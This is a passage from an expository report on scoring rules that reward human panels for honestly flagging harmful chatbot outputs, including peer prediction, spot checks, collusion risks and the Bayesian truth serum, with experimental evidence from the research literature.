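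Zheng and colleagues also considered readers who report a summary of their beliefs, such as how severe they expect a problem to be on average. If two readers make independent errors and the developer is unsure of the underlying probabilities, it can elicit such an average only if the average reveals the reader's full beliefs. The developer would therefore have to ask how likely the reader thinks each level of severity is, which is a lot to ask of someone who just wants to report a bad answer.

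### Where readers draw the line

The calculations so far assume that an output looks either harmful or fine. In practice, a reader might find an answer somewhat flattering, or a dose a little high, and have to decide whether it is bad enough to flag. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies how the payment rules affect that decision.

In their main model, a reader's impression is the output's true severity plus her own error, and both follow a bell curve. The developer announces a threshold and asks readers to flag anything above it. Readers gradually move the threshold to wherever they earn the most. Under output agreement, a threshold that starts even slightly above the middle keeps rising until nobody flags anything, and one that starts below the middle falls until readers flag everything.

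The multi-task rule prevents that collapse but can shift the standard readers apply. Suppose the developer wants readers to flag only the worst 5% of outputs, and readers' errors vary as much as true severity does. A reader whose impression falls on the threshold for flagging expects a partner to flag the same output 17% of the time, compared with 5% for an unrelated output. Flagging it therefore earns her 0.12 points on average, and saying "fine" loses her 0.12. Readers whose impressions fall just below the threshold also do better to flag, so the threshold falls. It stops falling only when readers flag half of all outputs, whatever standard the developer announced.

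This is a serious problem for oversight, because half of all answers would be far too many to investigate. How serious it is depends on the shape of the distribution, though. When Frongillo and colleagues simulated skewed distributions, the line settled closer to the longer tail. If outputs fall into clearly separate groups that readers perceive accurately, there are few borderline cases, as in the original example. The multi-task rule is therefore more promising for detecting invented legal precedents, since a precedent either exists or doesn't, than for detecting flattery, which comes in degrees.

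Frongillo and colleagues suggest offering more answers than the developer needs and merging them afterwards. With four levels of severity, and neighbouring levels counted as matches, the lines between them settled at three different places. The developer could count only the top level as harmful. But when severity and error vary equally, the top level still contains about 30% of outputs, which is better than half but far from 5%.

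### Readers who don't want the highest average

Almost all of these rules assume that a reader wants to maximise her average score. That holds if each extra point is worth the same to her, but often it isn't. If the developer gives a bonus to anyone who scores above a cutoff, a reader just below it may take risks, and one safely above it has no reason to keep trying. A reader who could lose her place on the panel cares most about avoiding a terrible score.

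Such a reader might do better by being dishonest. Suppose she and a partner both judge two outputs, and the developer uses each output once for the reward and once for the penalty. Her worst possible average score is −1, which an honest reader gets about 1.6% of the time, when her two verdicts differ and her partner disagrees with both. Someone who always says "fine" never gets that score, so she should always say "fine" if she only cares about avoiding it.

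Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore look for rules with a stronger guarantee. A rule is *stochastically dominant truthful* if a reader whose partner is honest has at least as good a chance of reaching any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then best for any reader who prefers higher scores, however much each point is worth to her.

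The developer can use a lottery, turning the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize, so that honesty gives the reader the best chance of winning. Miller and colleagues suggested lottery tickets for readers who dislike risk. But the multi-task score runs from −1 to 1, so an average of 0.061 becomes a 53% chance of winning, compared with 50% for someone who always says "fine", and few people would read carefully for three extra percentage points. Running many small lotteries on separate groups of outputs makes the total reward reflect effort more reliably, though the margin in each lottery is just as small.

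Zhang and colleagues' own rule, *enforced agreement*, needs no lottery when there are only two answers. The developer decides in advance how many flags each reader should have, such as 14 out of 100. If a reader flags only four outputs, software changes ten of her "fine" verdicts to flags at random before calculating her score. The developer then pays her simply for agreeing with her partner. Someone who always says "fine" gets 14 random flags and agrees with an honest partner 76% of the time, while an honest reader agrees about 81% of the time. The developer can still use the original verdicts to decide what to investigate.

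In simulations with 50 readers and 500 tasks, enforced agreement combined with a bonus for high scorers achieved a given level of effort on a smaller budget than the other rules. The simulated readers were made to follow the theory, so this isn't evidence of how people would respond. The guarantee also covers only a reader whose partner is honest. If both readers always say "fine", and the developer adjusts only the verdicts of the one it is scoring, their verdicts agree 86% of the time and they earn more than honest readers. Adjusting both sets of verdicts would reduce agreement to 76%.

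### What could serve as payment

Most people who report a chatbot's mistakes are not paid, and many use the chatbot for free. The theory doesn't require money, but it requires a reward that people want and that the developer can vary with the score.

Account credit is the closest substitute for cash. A developer could take a few cents off a subscription, or offer free users extra messages. Extra messages are worth nothing to someone who never reaches the limit, so a lottery for a free month might motivate more people. Google's Local Guides programme, which began in 2015, rewarded people for reviewing places and gave them a terabyte of online storage after 200 contributions. As Shnayder and colleagues point out, the programme rewarded the quantity of reviews regardless of their quality. A contributor with 190 reviews therefore had a good reason to rush through the last ten.

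Status can also motivate people. Miller and colleagues give the examples of Slashdot, a news site whose users earned "karma" points, ePinions, which highlighted its best reviewers' work, and chess players, who compete harder for a rating with no cash value. But Slashdot's staff noticed that some users submitted ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments, so points alone didn't ensure care. Chatbot users also have no audience for their status unless the developer creates one.

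The developer could reward high scorers by giving their future flags more weight. This costs nothing and appeals to people who care about the system's behaviour, but also to attackers, who could build up a good record in order to lie later. Faster replies from staff would be a safer reward, and one that Allan Brooks would have valued greatly.

Whatever the reward, the developer has to decide what happens to people with negative scores. It can deduct points it invented, but it can't easily charge volunteers money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment so that nobody can lose. In the running example, an honest reader then earns 1.061 points per output, and someone who always says "fine" earns 1. About 94% of the budget would go to the point that people can earn without reading, and anyone with 200 accounts could collect that point 200 times.

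These problems are much smaller on a panel of people whose identities the developer has checked. The developer can pay panelists for their time, as a hospital might pay clinicians to review an AI scribe's notes, and use peer prediction only to set a bonus. Ordinary users could still flag anything without payment, and their flags would help the developer choose what to show the panel.

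## Low effort, collusion and the use of spot checks

Under peer prediction, a panel member who expects the others to say "fine" without reading the outputs has no reason to read them either. No scoring rule that uses only reports can rule this out. Waggoner and Chen (2013) proved this in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* by first considering members who ignore the outputs and simply choose what to report. Their pay then depends only on their choices, so they are playing an ordinary game. John Nash showed that every such game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium, as long as players may choose at random. If members can see the outputs but the others keep to their equilibrium choices, what one member sees doesn't help her predict their reports, so she has no reason to change hers. A form that offers only "harmful" and "fine" therefore always has an uninformative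 equilibrium.

Waggoner and Chen found a related problem with experts. If a pharmacist is the only panel member who can recognise a wrong dose, the others' reports will be the same whether the dose is right or wrong, so comparing her report with theirs can't give her a strict incentive to report the error.

### A cue that everybody can see

The multi-task rule pays nothing to readers who always give the same answer, but its guarantee assumes that judging quality is the only way they can coordinate. Gao and colleagues dropped that assumption in their 2016 paper.

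Suppose half of a chatbot's answers contain a bulleted list, and lists are unrelated to harm. If every reader flags the answers with lists, two readers always agree on a shared output and agree half the time on different outputs. Each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per output without reading the answers, compared with 0.061 for honest readers. Flagging by such a cue scores higher than honest reading if the cue appears in about 3% to 97% of outputs.

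A developer might get suspicious if readers flagged half of all outputs, since honest readers flag 14%. But readers could base their flags on a cue that appears in 14% of outputs and still score 0.24.

Gao and colleagues proved that this problem affects every "universal" mechanism, meaning one that works with any group of three or more reporters and without knowledge of the probabilities behind their impressions. Such a mechanism bases payment only on the pattern of reports. If one pattern pays more than another, then in some possible situation the cue produces the better-paid pattern and honest reading produces the other. If both patterns pay the same, readers still prefer the cue because it takes no effort. So no universal mechanism can guarantee that honest effort is always a reader's best option. Honest reading can still pay best in a particular case, if no low-effort cue happens to produce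 a better-paid pattern.

De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, think students who grade each other's work are very unlikely to coordinate like this. The students would have to agree on a scheme in advance, and those who would get bad marks from it would object. De Alfaro and colleagues never saw it happen in CrowdGrader, their grading tool. Members of a panel that judges a chatbot have less reason to object, since none of their own work is being graded. They may not need an agreement either, if people in a hurry all take the same shortcut. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, give the example of people who are supposed to judge whether a language model's answers are true but instead judge whether they sound authoritative.

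### What paid participants did

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known experiment on coordination. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round the group visited one of two kinds of house. One kind gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and otherwise the children got gummy bears. Each player privately saw her own sweet and told a clown which sweet she had received. The clown paid her according to how her claim compared with the others' claims. The same group played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims.

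The researchers tried four peer-prediction payment rules:

| Rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% on M&M's |
| Three players, both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | about 36% on gummy bears |
| Four players, no equilibrium with identical claims | $0.90 | $0.80 | not an equilibrium |
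| Four players, identical claims pay badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% |

At most 5% of games under the first two rules ended with everyone honest, and none did under the last two. Making identical claims unattractive stopped players from coordinating on them but didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players adopted a strategy close to guessing. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds of them were honest throughout.

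This is good evidence that peer prediction can lead people to guess what others will report when they would otherwise have reported honestly. It is much weaker evidence about effort, because players only had to look at a sweet. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and players had many rounds with the same partners to learn each other's habits. Gao, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that peer prediction may do better where honest reporting takes much more work than the alternatives. Flat pay is unlikely to get the same honesty from a panel that has to read long medical answers.

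*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) used a more tedious task. Workers counted the 34 cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The researchers told some workers that such images showed 60 devices on average, which gave them an easy wrong answer to lean towards. With no bonus, this hint increased the error in the workers' average answer from 1.1 devices to 5.6. A bonus for matching another worker's count reduced the error to 3.3.

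The researchers also tested the *peer truth serum*, a rule that pays more for agreeing on a surprising answer. In theory, the bonus for a match is a constant divided by how common the answer is. In the experiment, workers got one cent for a match close to the expected answer and six cents for a match anywhere else. Their average was off by 0.8, a significant improvement over no bonus, though the advantage over the simple matching bonus could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Another group with no bonus and lower pay was off by 2.8, so differences between groups of workers may also explain part of the gain.

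The workers didn't seem to coordinate on an uninformative answer. They did the task once, without seeing anyone else's count, and could give many different answers. A panel that marks outputs "harmful" or "fine" has only two possible answers, which makes coordination easier. The researchers had also planted the figure of 60 as a shared cue, so they knew which answers deserved a smaller bonus. A developer often won't know which shortcut its readers are taking. *Incentives for effort in crowdsourcing using the peer truth serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) generalised the rule and reports that further experiments supported its theoretical properties.

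Laboratory results can also be too noisy to support a conclusion. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of this research, describes a 2020 trial of peer prediction for long-term forecasts. Participants in every group did worse on average than random guessing would have.

Coordination has also happened outside the laboratory. De Alfaro and colleagues describe a university class of 83 students who graded five of their classmates' submissions for each of 27 assignments. Part of each student's mark depended on how closely her grades matched the consensus. By the 13th assignment, 60% of students were giving top marks to everything they graded. Careful graders lost marks for disagreeing, which gave them a reason to join in. The share of students giving only top marks fell sharply when the instructor announced a penalty, and rose again once the penalty turned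 out not to work. The students also had a motive that a chatbot panel lacks, because top marks for everyone raised everyone's grades.

### How a shortcut spreads

Simulations can show whether honesty survives when people gradually copy whatever pays. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated a large population of graders in which each strategy grows or shrinks according to

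growth in a strategy's share = its share × (its average pay − the population's average pay)

The simulations were based on the same online-course grades as the study of correlated agreement, and each one started from 100 random mixtures of strategies. Under output agreement and the original peer-prediction rule, graders often drifted towards giving everything the same grade, sometimes even when at least half of them started out honest. The multi-task rules led to honesty from many more starting points, and correlated agreement was the most reliable.

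The simulated graders could exaggerate, merge neighbouring grades or always give the same grade, but they couldn't follow a cue unrelated to quality. Adding that option to the running example changes the result. Let x be the share of honest readers, and let everyone else flag answers that contain lists. If reading an output takes effort worth 0.01 points, an honest reader earns 0.061x − 0.01 on average, and a cue-follower earns 0.5(1 − x). Honesty spreads only if x starts above 91%, so a panel that starts with 85% honest readers would end up with none.

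### Checking some of the reports

A spot check compares a randomly chosen report with a trusted judgement of the same output. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), a peer-grading system, a teaching assistant regrades a random selection of assignments and then grades the students' reviews of them. Instructors can also target the checks, for example at unusually high grades.

How the check scores a report matters because, as explained earlier, simply paying for correct verdicts favours readers who always say "fine", who are right 95% of the time, over honest readers, who are right 90% of the time.

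Gao and colleagues correct for chance as the multi-task rule does, but compare each report with a trusted verdict instead of another reader's report. An honest reader matches the verdict on the same output 90% of the time and the verdict on a different output 82.4% of the time, so she earns the difference, 0.076 points per check. A reader who always says "fine", or who follows a cue unrelated to harm, earns zero on average.

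The correction works because it rewards a reader for what she learned beyond the base rate. If staff are equally likely to use each of her verdicts for the reward and for the penalty, the average scores are:

| How the output looked to her | Chance of harm | Score for flagging it | Score for saying "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 32% | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Fine | 0.6% | −0.04 | 0.04 |

Honesty pays more in both rows, whatever the other readers do.

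If each report has a probability p of being checked, and unchecked reports earn a flat reward, honest reading pays when

0.076p − 0.01 > 0

Checking about 13% of reports is therefore enough. A panel that gives 10,000 verdicts a day would need about 1,300 checks, which would take 14 full-time reviewers at five minutes per check. If three readers judge each output, one trusted verdict checks all three, so five reviewers can do the work.

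The calculation assumes that the trusted verdict is always right, that readers want the highest average pay and that they can't predict which reports staff will check. Random mistakes by staff change the result only slightly. If staff are only as accurate as the readers, the necessary share rises from 13% to about 16%. But if staff are also in a hurry and fall for the same cue as the readers, the checks reward readers for following that cue.

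A partly informative cue also means that staff have to check more reports. If answers that sound hesitant are more often wrong, and a lazy reader can reach 70% accuracy from tone alone, she earns 0.038 per check without effort. Staff then have to check 26% of reports to make careful reading worthwhile for her.

The check rate needed also depends on how common harm is and how hard it is to spot. For the harm with a 0.076% base rate, an honest reader earns only 0.0012 points per check, so even checking every report wouldn't make up for an effort of 0.01. Checking every report also isn't enough at 55% accuracy with the original 5% base rate. In these cases, the developer could raise the value of a point or choose the outputs more carefully. If users have already flagged half of the panel's outputs, as suggested earlier, checking about 4% of reports is enough.

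Staff also have to check some outputs that the panel called "fine". If they checked only flagged outputs, as a busy team naturally would, someone who never flags any could collect the flat reward indefinitely without reading them.

In CrowdGrader, 24.3% of students gave top marks to everything they graded before instructors and teaching assistants could add their own grades, compared with 11.3% on assignments where they did. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that collusion on unjustified top marks effectively stopped. That seems too strong, because instructors gave a grade more than 10% lower for over a quarter of the top marks they reviewed. The two figures also come from different assignments, and instructors chose whether to add grades. Still, the large drop that coincided with this simple measure is encouraging.

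### Does peer prediction help once there are checks?

It seems wasteful to pay a flat reward for the other 87% of reports, when the developer could score them by peer prediction. Gao and colleagues showed that this can backfire. If readers follow the cue that appears in half of the outputs, they earn nothing from checks but 0.5 from every unchecked report. For honesty to pay better, the developer needs

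0.076p + 0.061(1 − p) − 0.01 > 0.5(1 − p)

so it has to check about 87% of reports instead of 13%. If everyone else is already following the cue, it has to check about 89% before a single reader would gain by switching to honesty.

The general proof covers every universal peer-prediction mechanism the researchers knew of. Under its assumptions, adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. The flat reward also gives a stronger guarantee, because each reader does best by being honest even if everyone else cheats.

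The comparison is very different if readers don't coordinate on a cue. A reader who expects honest partners earns 0.061 − 0.01 = 0.051 points from peer prediction without any checks, and would earn nothing if she were the only one following the cue. So the value of peer prediction depends on how likely readers are to settle on a shortcut, and experimental results on this conflict.

Xu and colleagues argue that Gao and colleagues' conclusion is too broad. They measure a mechanism by its *spot-check equivalence*, which is the share of tasks a pure spot-checking scheme would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same money. They simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks with four possible answers, and paid workers according to how many others they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, correlated agreement did as well as checking about 50% of the tasks, and output agreement did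 as well as checking more than 60%. All the peer-prediction rules did much worse when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on noisy reports from the others.

These results don't show that the cue problem is harmless, because the simulated workers had no shared cue to follow. They always reported what they saw, and those who made less effort gave more random answers. The four answers were also roughly equally common, which helps explain why output agreement did so well, even though it rewards readers for hiding harm when only 5% of outputs are harmful. Xu and colleagues accept that low-effort cues could still be a very strong objection to peer prediction, since such cues exist in many real tasks.

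Gao and colleagues hold the reward for each check fixed and try to minimise the number of checks. A developer can instead double the value of each point and halve the share of reports checked, from about 13% to 6.6%, but a panel member's pay then depends more on luck. If reading an output takes ten cents' worth of effort, a point is worth $10 at the 13% rate and $20 at 6.6%, so an honest reader could lose $20 on one unlucky check. Few people would accept that unless their basic pay covered the loss.

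### Letting readers check other readers

With random checks, the staff's work grows in proportion to the number of readers. De Alfaro and colleagues propose a hierarchy that avoids this. Staff check a few readers, those readers check others, and so on down. Each reader shares one output with the person above her, without knowing which one. Staff checks keep the top readers honest, which gives each layer below a reason to be honest in turn.

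In the running example, honesty earns a reader 0.061 points each time she is compared with an honest reader above her. If each person judges six outputs, one of which the person above also judges, honesty earns slightly more than 0.01 points per output, which just covers the effort. Four layers would contain 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,554 readers, and staff would have to judge only six outputs.

That takes remarkably little staff effort, but it is fragile. One careless reader in the top layer can remove the incentive for up to 258 people below her, and even a rumour that she is careless could have the same effect. A developer would be wise to use smaller groups and have staff check some readers in every layer. The CrowdGrader figures come from direct checks by instructors, so they don't show how well a hierarchy works.

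Xu and colleagues describe another kind of hierarchy, a mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays careful readers for correctly predicting what less careful ones will say. It assumes that someone who reads an answer closely also notices the superficial cues that a quick glance would reveal. A pharmacist might report that a dose is wrong and predict that most people will call the answer fine because it sounds confident. Each reader has to do more work, but the developer could learn which answers are misleading as well as which are wrong.

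### When the outcome is worth more than the reward

All of these rules assume that readers care about their pay and not about what the developer does with their reports. Waggoner and Chen build this assumption into their definition of the problem. It is reasonable for people labelling photographs, but not for a company's competitor or the supporters of a government, who may have motives to report falsely.

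Spot checks are a small deterrent. With a 13% spot-check rate and each point worth $10, a reader who flags an output that looked fine to her loses about 12 cents on average. Hiding an apparent harm costs her about 71 cents on average. Anyone who would gain more than these amounts from the corresponding false report is better off lying. To deter someone who would gain $1,000 from one false flag, the developer would have to make each point worth about $86,000.

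Threatening to remove people from the panel gives them more to lose, but removing them fairly is hard when even a careful reader's flags are mostly wrong. Staff would need to see a long run of errors, or errors that always favour the same side, before removing anyone, and someone who only wants to influence one decision can stop before that point.

Honest people can also stay silent when a truthful report would harm them. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that people may lie if the truth would compromise their privacy. A doctor who approved an AI scribe's wrong dose without noticing it may not want to report the error, because doing so would reveal her own mistake. A small payment won't persuade her, but she might report it if promised that her employer won't learn her name.

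Reducing what people can gain from lying is usually cheaper than paying them enough to outweigh that gain. For example, staff can examine flagged outputs before the developer changes the model. These checks are separate from the random ones that determine readers' pay, and they should focus on the reports that could do the most damage if false.

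## The Bayesian truth serum

The original peer prediction method can reward lies if the developer misjudges how common harmful outputs are. The Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need the developer's estimate. It asks each reader whether an output is harmful, and also to predict what percentage of readers will call it harmful. A reader's answer earns a high score if it is more common than readers collectively predicted.

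### The formula

In Prelec (2019), *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, a reader who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where x̄ⱼ is the share of readers who gave answer j, yⱼ is her own forecast of that share, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everybody's forecasts of it. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The first term, the *information score*, depends on her answer. The second term, the *forecast score*, depends on her forecast. It is zero if she forecast every share perfectly, and negative otherwise.

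Suppose 30% of readers call an output harmful, and everyone had forecast 20%. The information score is ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5 = 0.41 for "harmful" and ln(0.70/0.80) = ln 0.875 = −0.13 for "fine". The inaccurate forecast lowers each reader's score by 0.03, so the totals are 0.38 for "harmful" and −0.16 for "fine".

These totals average zero across all readers, whatever their answers and forecasts, because BTS only moves points from some readers to others. A developer that wants to pay everyone has to add a fixed amount.

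### Why honesty pays

A reader's impression is evidence of what other readers will see. In the running example, a reader who sees apparent harm expects 36% of other readers to flag the output, while one who sees nothing wrong expects 10%.

Suppose Ana sees apparent harm and expects 36% of readers to answer "harmful". She expects readers who saw the same thing to forecast 36% too, and the rest to forecast 10%, so the average forecast should be about 19%. She therefore expects "harmful" to be more common than forecast, even though she thinks most readers will say "fine".

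Ben sees nothing wrong with the output and expects 90% of readers to say "fine". The few who saw harm will forecast that only 64% say "fine", which lowers the average forecast to about 87%. He therefore expects "fine" to be more common than the average forecast. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) makes the same argument about people who exaggerate their tax deductions. People who exaggerate think the practice is more common than honest taxpayers do, so each group expects its own answer to be surprisingly common.

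If a large panel judges the output honestly, the average information scores are:

| How the output looked to her | Score for flagging it | Score for saying "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.22 | −0.58 |
| Fine | −0.16 | 0.03 |

Honest reports score higher in both rows. With the forecast score included, an honest reader averages zero, while a reader who skips the output, says "fine" and always forecasts that 14% of reports will be flags averages −0.14. But BTS still has an uninformative equilibrium, because if everyone says "fine" and forecasts that everyone will, they also average zero without having to read the output.

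The proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires a *common prior*, meaning that readers start with the same beliefs about how common harm is and how often people misjudge it. Their forecasts then differ only because of what they saw. The developer doesn't need to know the prior.

Real readers won't share exactly the same prior, but BTS can tolerate some disagreement. The pharmacist in the earlier example knew that only 1% of the answers she reviewed were harmful, so original peer prediction rewarded her for hiding apparent harm. Under BTS, she does best to flag it if the rest of the panel believes the base rate is 5%. She would gain by hiding it only if she thought the rate was below about 0.8%. Someone who distrusts AI enough to think over 39% of outputs are harmful would do best to flag even the ones that look fine to her.

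The proof also needs a sample large enough that one reader's answer has almost no effect on the totals and the actual share of flags is close to what the prior implies for that kind of output. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) gives an example in which there is a 70% chance that a product gives 80% of people a good experience, and a 30% chance that it gives only 10% of people one. In a very large group, someone who had a good experience scores an average of 0.19 for saying so and −0.24 for denying it. In a group of three, she scores an average of −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. The number of people needed depends on the prior, so a developer that doesn't know the prior can't tell whether its panel is big enough.

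### Versions for small panels

Witkowski and Parkes's robust BTS works with any group of three or more. It uses the same two questions but scores each reader against two others.

To score Ana, the developer adjusts Ben's forecast, y, by the smaller of y and 1 − y, moving it up if she flags the output and down if she says "fine". If Ben forecast 36%, a flag from Ana raises this to 72%, and "fine" lowers it to 0%. The developer then applies the quadratic scoring rule to the adjusted forecast, using the answer of a third reader, Cara, as the outcome. It scores Ana's own forecast against Cara's answer in the same way.

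Ben's forecast is halfway between the two adjusted ones, and the quadratic rule gives a higher average score to whichever adjusted forecast is closer to Ana's real belief. If Ana knew that Ben had seen apparent harm, and she had seen it too, she would put the chance of Cara flagging the output at 75%. That is closer to 71% than to 0%, so she should flag it. If the output looked fine to her, she would put the chance at 14%, which is closer to 0%, so she shouldn't. The same reasoning applies if Ben saw nothing wrong, so Ana doesn't need to know his forecast to see that honesty is best.

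On average over both possibilities for Ben, hiding apparent harm lowers Ana's score by 0.21 points, and falsely flagging harm lowers it by 0.03. Her total score is always between 0 and 2, whereas in the original BTS a forecast of 0% or 100% can make it infinitely negative. The robust version still requires a common prior. It allows only two answers, but Radanovic and Faltings extended the approach to more than two in 2013.

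A *Bayesian market* may be easier for readers to understand. Niklas Lehmann describes it in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, his 2024 review of more than 25 mechanisms. The developer offers an asset that will be worth one cent for each percent of readers who buy it. At a price of 20 cents, a reader who saw apparent harm buys the asset because they expect it to be worth 36 cents, and one who saw nothing wrong bets against it because they expect 10 cents. Each reader makes only one decision, which tells the developer what they saw, but the developer has to set a price between the two expected values.

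### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to select an answer rather than to reward honesty. Its *surprisingly popular* rule takes people's answers as given and selects the one that is more popular than people predicted, which may not be the majority's choice.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. According to Prelec's figures, 67% of people said yes, but the average forecast for "yes" was 77%. "No" got 33% of the votes, more than the 23% forecast, so the rule selected it. That was correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who knew this also realised that many others wouldn't, while people who chose Philadelphia expected most others to agree. Both groups were equally confident, so giving more weight to confident voters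 wouldn't have helped. For Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina, 64% said yes, more than the 59% forecast, so the rule kept the majority's answer.

The researchers also tried the rule on general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the auction prices of artworks. Across all the areas they tested, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, according to MIT News, and 22% to 24% fewer than two methods that used people's confidence.

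Lehmann objects that these are weak baselines because nobody would use a majority vote for serious forecasting. The objection is weaker for a panel reviewing a chatbot's answers, where a majority vote is the obvious alternative. He also reports that Wilkening and colleagues replicated the original result in 2022 but found no significant advantage over majority voting in their own study.

For AI outputs, the rule looks most promising when a minority recognises a plausible error. Suppose a chatbot confidently recommends a wrong dose, and the pharmacists on a panel call the answer harmful but expect most others to miss the error. If 30% of the panel call it harmful and the forecast was 20%, as in the first example, a majority vote would clear the answer and the surprisingly popular rule would reject it. But the rule can only correct an error that someone on the panel recognises. If an alarming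 medical term makes every reader call a harmless answer harmful, they will all have forecast that 36% would do so, and "harmful" will be both unanimous and surprisingly popular.

### Does the scoring make people more honest?

In BTS experiments, researchers usually tell participants that a formula rewards honesty, without explaining how. Any improvement could therefore come from the scores, from participants' belief that the formula can detect lies, or from the extra thought required to predict other people's answers.

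*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating Mechanical Turk workers to classify a website's content, with 1,233 observations. In a summary for Boing Boing, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the researchers called BTS and a financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers the "two clear front-runners". Both treatments combined money with a reason to think about what other workers would answer. That combination may have been enough to improve accuracy, so the result isn't strong evidence for the BTS formula in particular.

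Weaver and Prelec measured dishonesty more directly. They showed people lists of names, brands and scientific terms, a third of which they had invented, and asked which ones people recognised. Some participants also earned money for every item they claimed to know. The table shows what share of the invented items people claimed to recognise:

| Experiment | Participants | Without BTS | With BTS |
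|---|---|---|---|
| First, no reward for claiming | 133 in total | 20% | 14% |
| First, 10 cents per claim | (same experiment) | 42% | 14% |
| Second, no reward for claiming | 117 in total | 24% | 13% |
| Second, 25 cents per claim | (same experiment) | 55% | 16% |
| Fourth, 15 cents per claim, compared with a signed oath | 70 | 52% | 21% |

These are large effects, especially where people had a financial reason to exaggerate. In the first experiment, participants with BTS recognised about as many genuine items as the control group, so they weren't just claiming less of everything. They also spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questionnaire, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds for the others, which suggests they took more care.

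In the fifth experiment, 114 people voted on whether to donate $4 each to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. BTS brought the hypothetical figure down to 47%. Barrage and Lee found a smaller improvement in a similar 2010 study. In Lehmann's summary, support was 40% in real votes and 81% in hypothetical ones, which fell to 66% with BTS.

Weaver and Prelec's third experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the scores. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, and then showed them the payment after each item. People claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, and by the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer than the control group in the second experiment had. They apparently learned from the payments alone not to exaggerate. But the sample was small,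 and participants needed dozens of questions with immediate feedback to learn this, which someone who files one report about a chatbot would not get.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each "heads" they reported. Among 2,032 people in the control group, 43% of the reported flips were tails. Among 1,822 people who were told about BTS, the figure was 47%, so BTS removed a little over half of the shortfall from the 50% expected from honest reports. Lehmann considers this a poor test, because people know how often coins land on tails and have no need to flip one.

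A second experiment by Frank and colleagues, using dice, helps separate the effect of showing people scores from the effect of telling them their honesty will be assessed. One group of 1,010 people was only told that an algorithm would assess their honesty, while another 947 people could also see the current score for each option. Both groups were more honest than the 1,050 people in the control group, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the first group may have improved only because of the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty, and that "the threat of an angry god" might work as well. They ruled out higher pay as an explanation, since paying the control group more didn't make it more honest.

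The most careful attempt to separate the parts of the treatment, Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, found no effect. It was a registered report, so reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They asked 706 people in the UK to rate their agreement with seven philosophical statements, on subjects such as torture and determinism. One group received BTS, a second could earn the same bonus for "quality" with no mention of honesty, a third made forecasts without a bonus, and a fourth received only the basic payment.

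Answers in the BTS and basic-payment groups didn't differ significantly on any of the seven questions, although an earlier study of the same questions had found differences on four. The average effect size (Cramér's V, where 0 means no difference) was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the earlier study. The difference on one question narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.007, with a p-value of 0.007006. The later study was too small to reliably detect effects below 0.1. On one question, people who made forecasts without a bonus answered differently from those who received the basic payment, which is weak evidence that forecasting itself can change an answer.

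These findings are more compatible with Weaver and Prelec's than they seem. People had little to gain from lying about determinism, so there may have been no dishonesty for BTS to remove. The registered report gives grounds to doubt that BTS improves ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence about how BTS affects people who have a reason to lie.

Lehmann judges the evidence for the mechanisms he reviewed to be "limited and generally weak", and he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The usual procedure, which he calls the *intimidation method*, is to tell people that honesty will maximise their pay. This is potentially deceptive, because it is guaranteed to be true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. He thinks the method slightly but reliably improves accuracy, but researchers have tested the effect of telling people this much more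 thoroughly than the mechanism itself. Baillon and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the Bayesian market, in which participants knew exactly how the payments worked. They put in more effort than people on flat pay, though less than people paid for verifiably correct answers.

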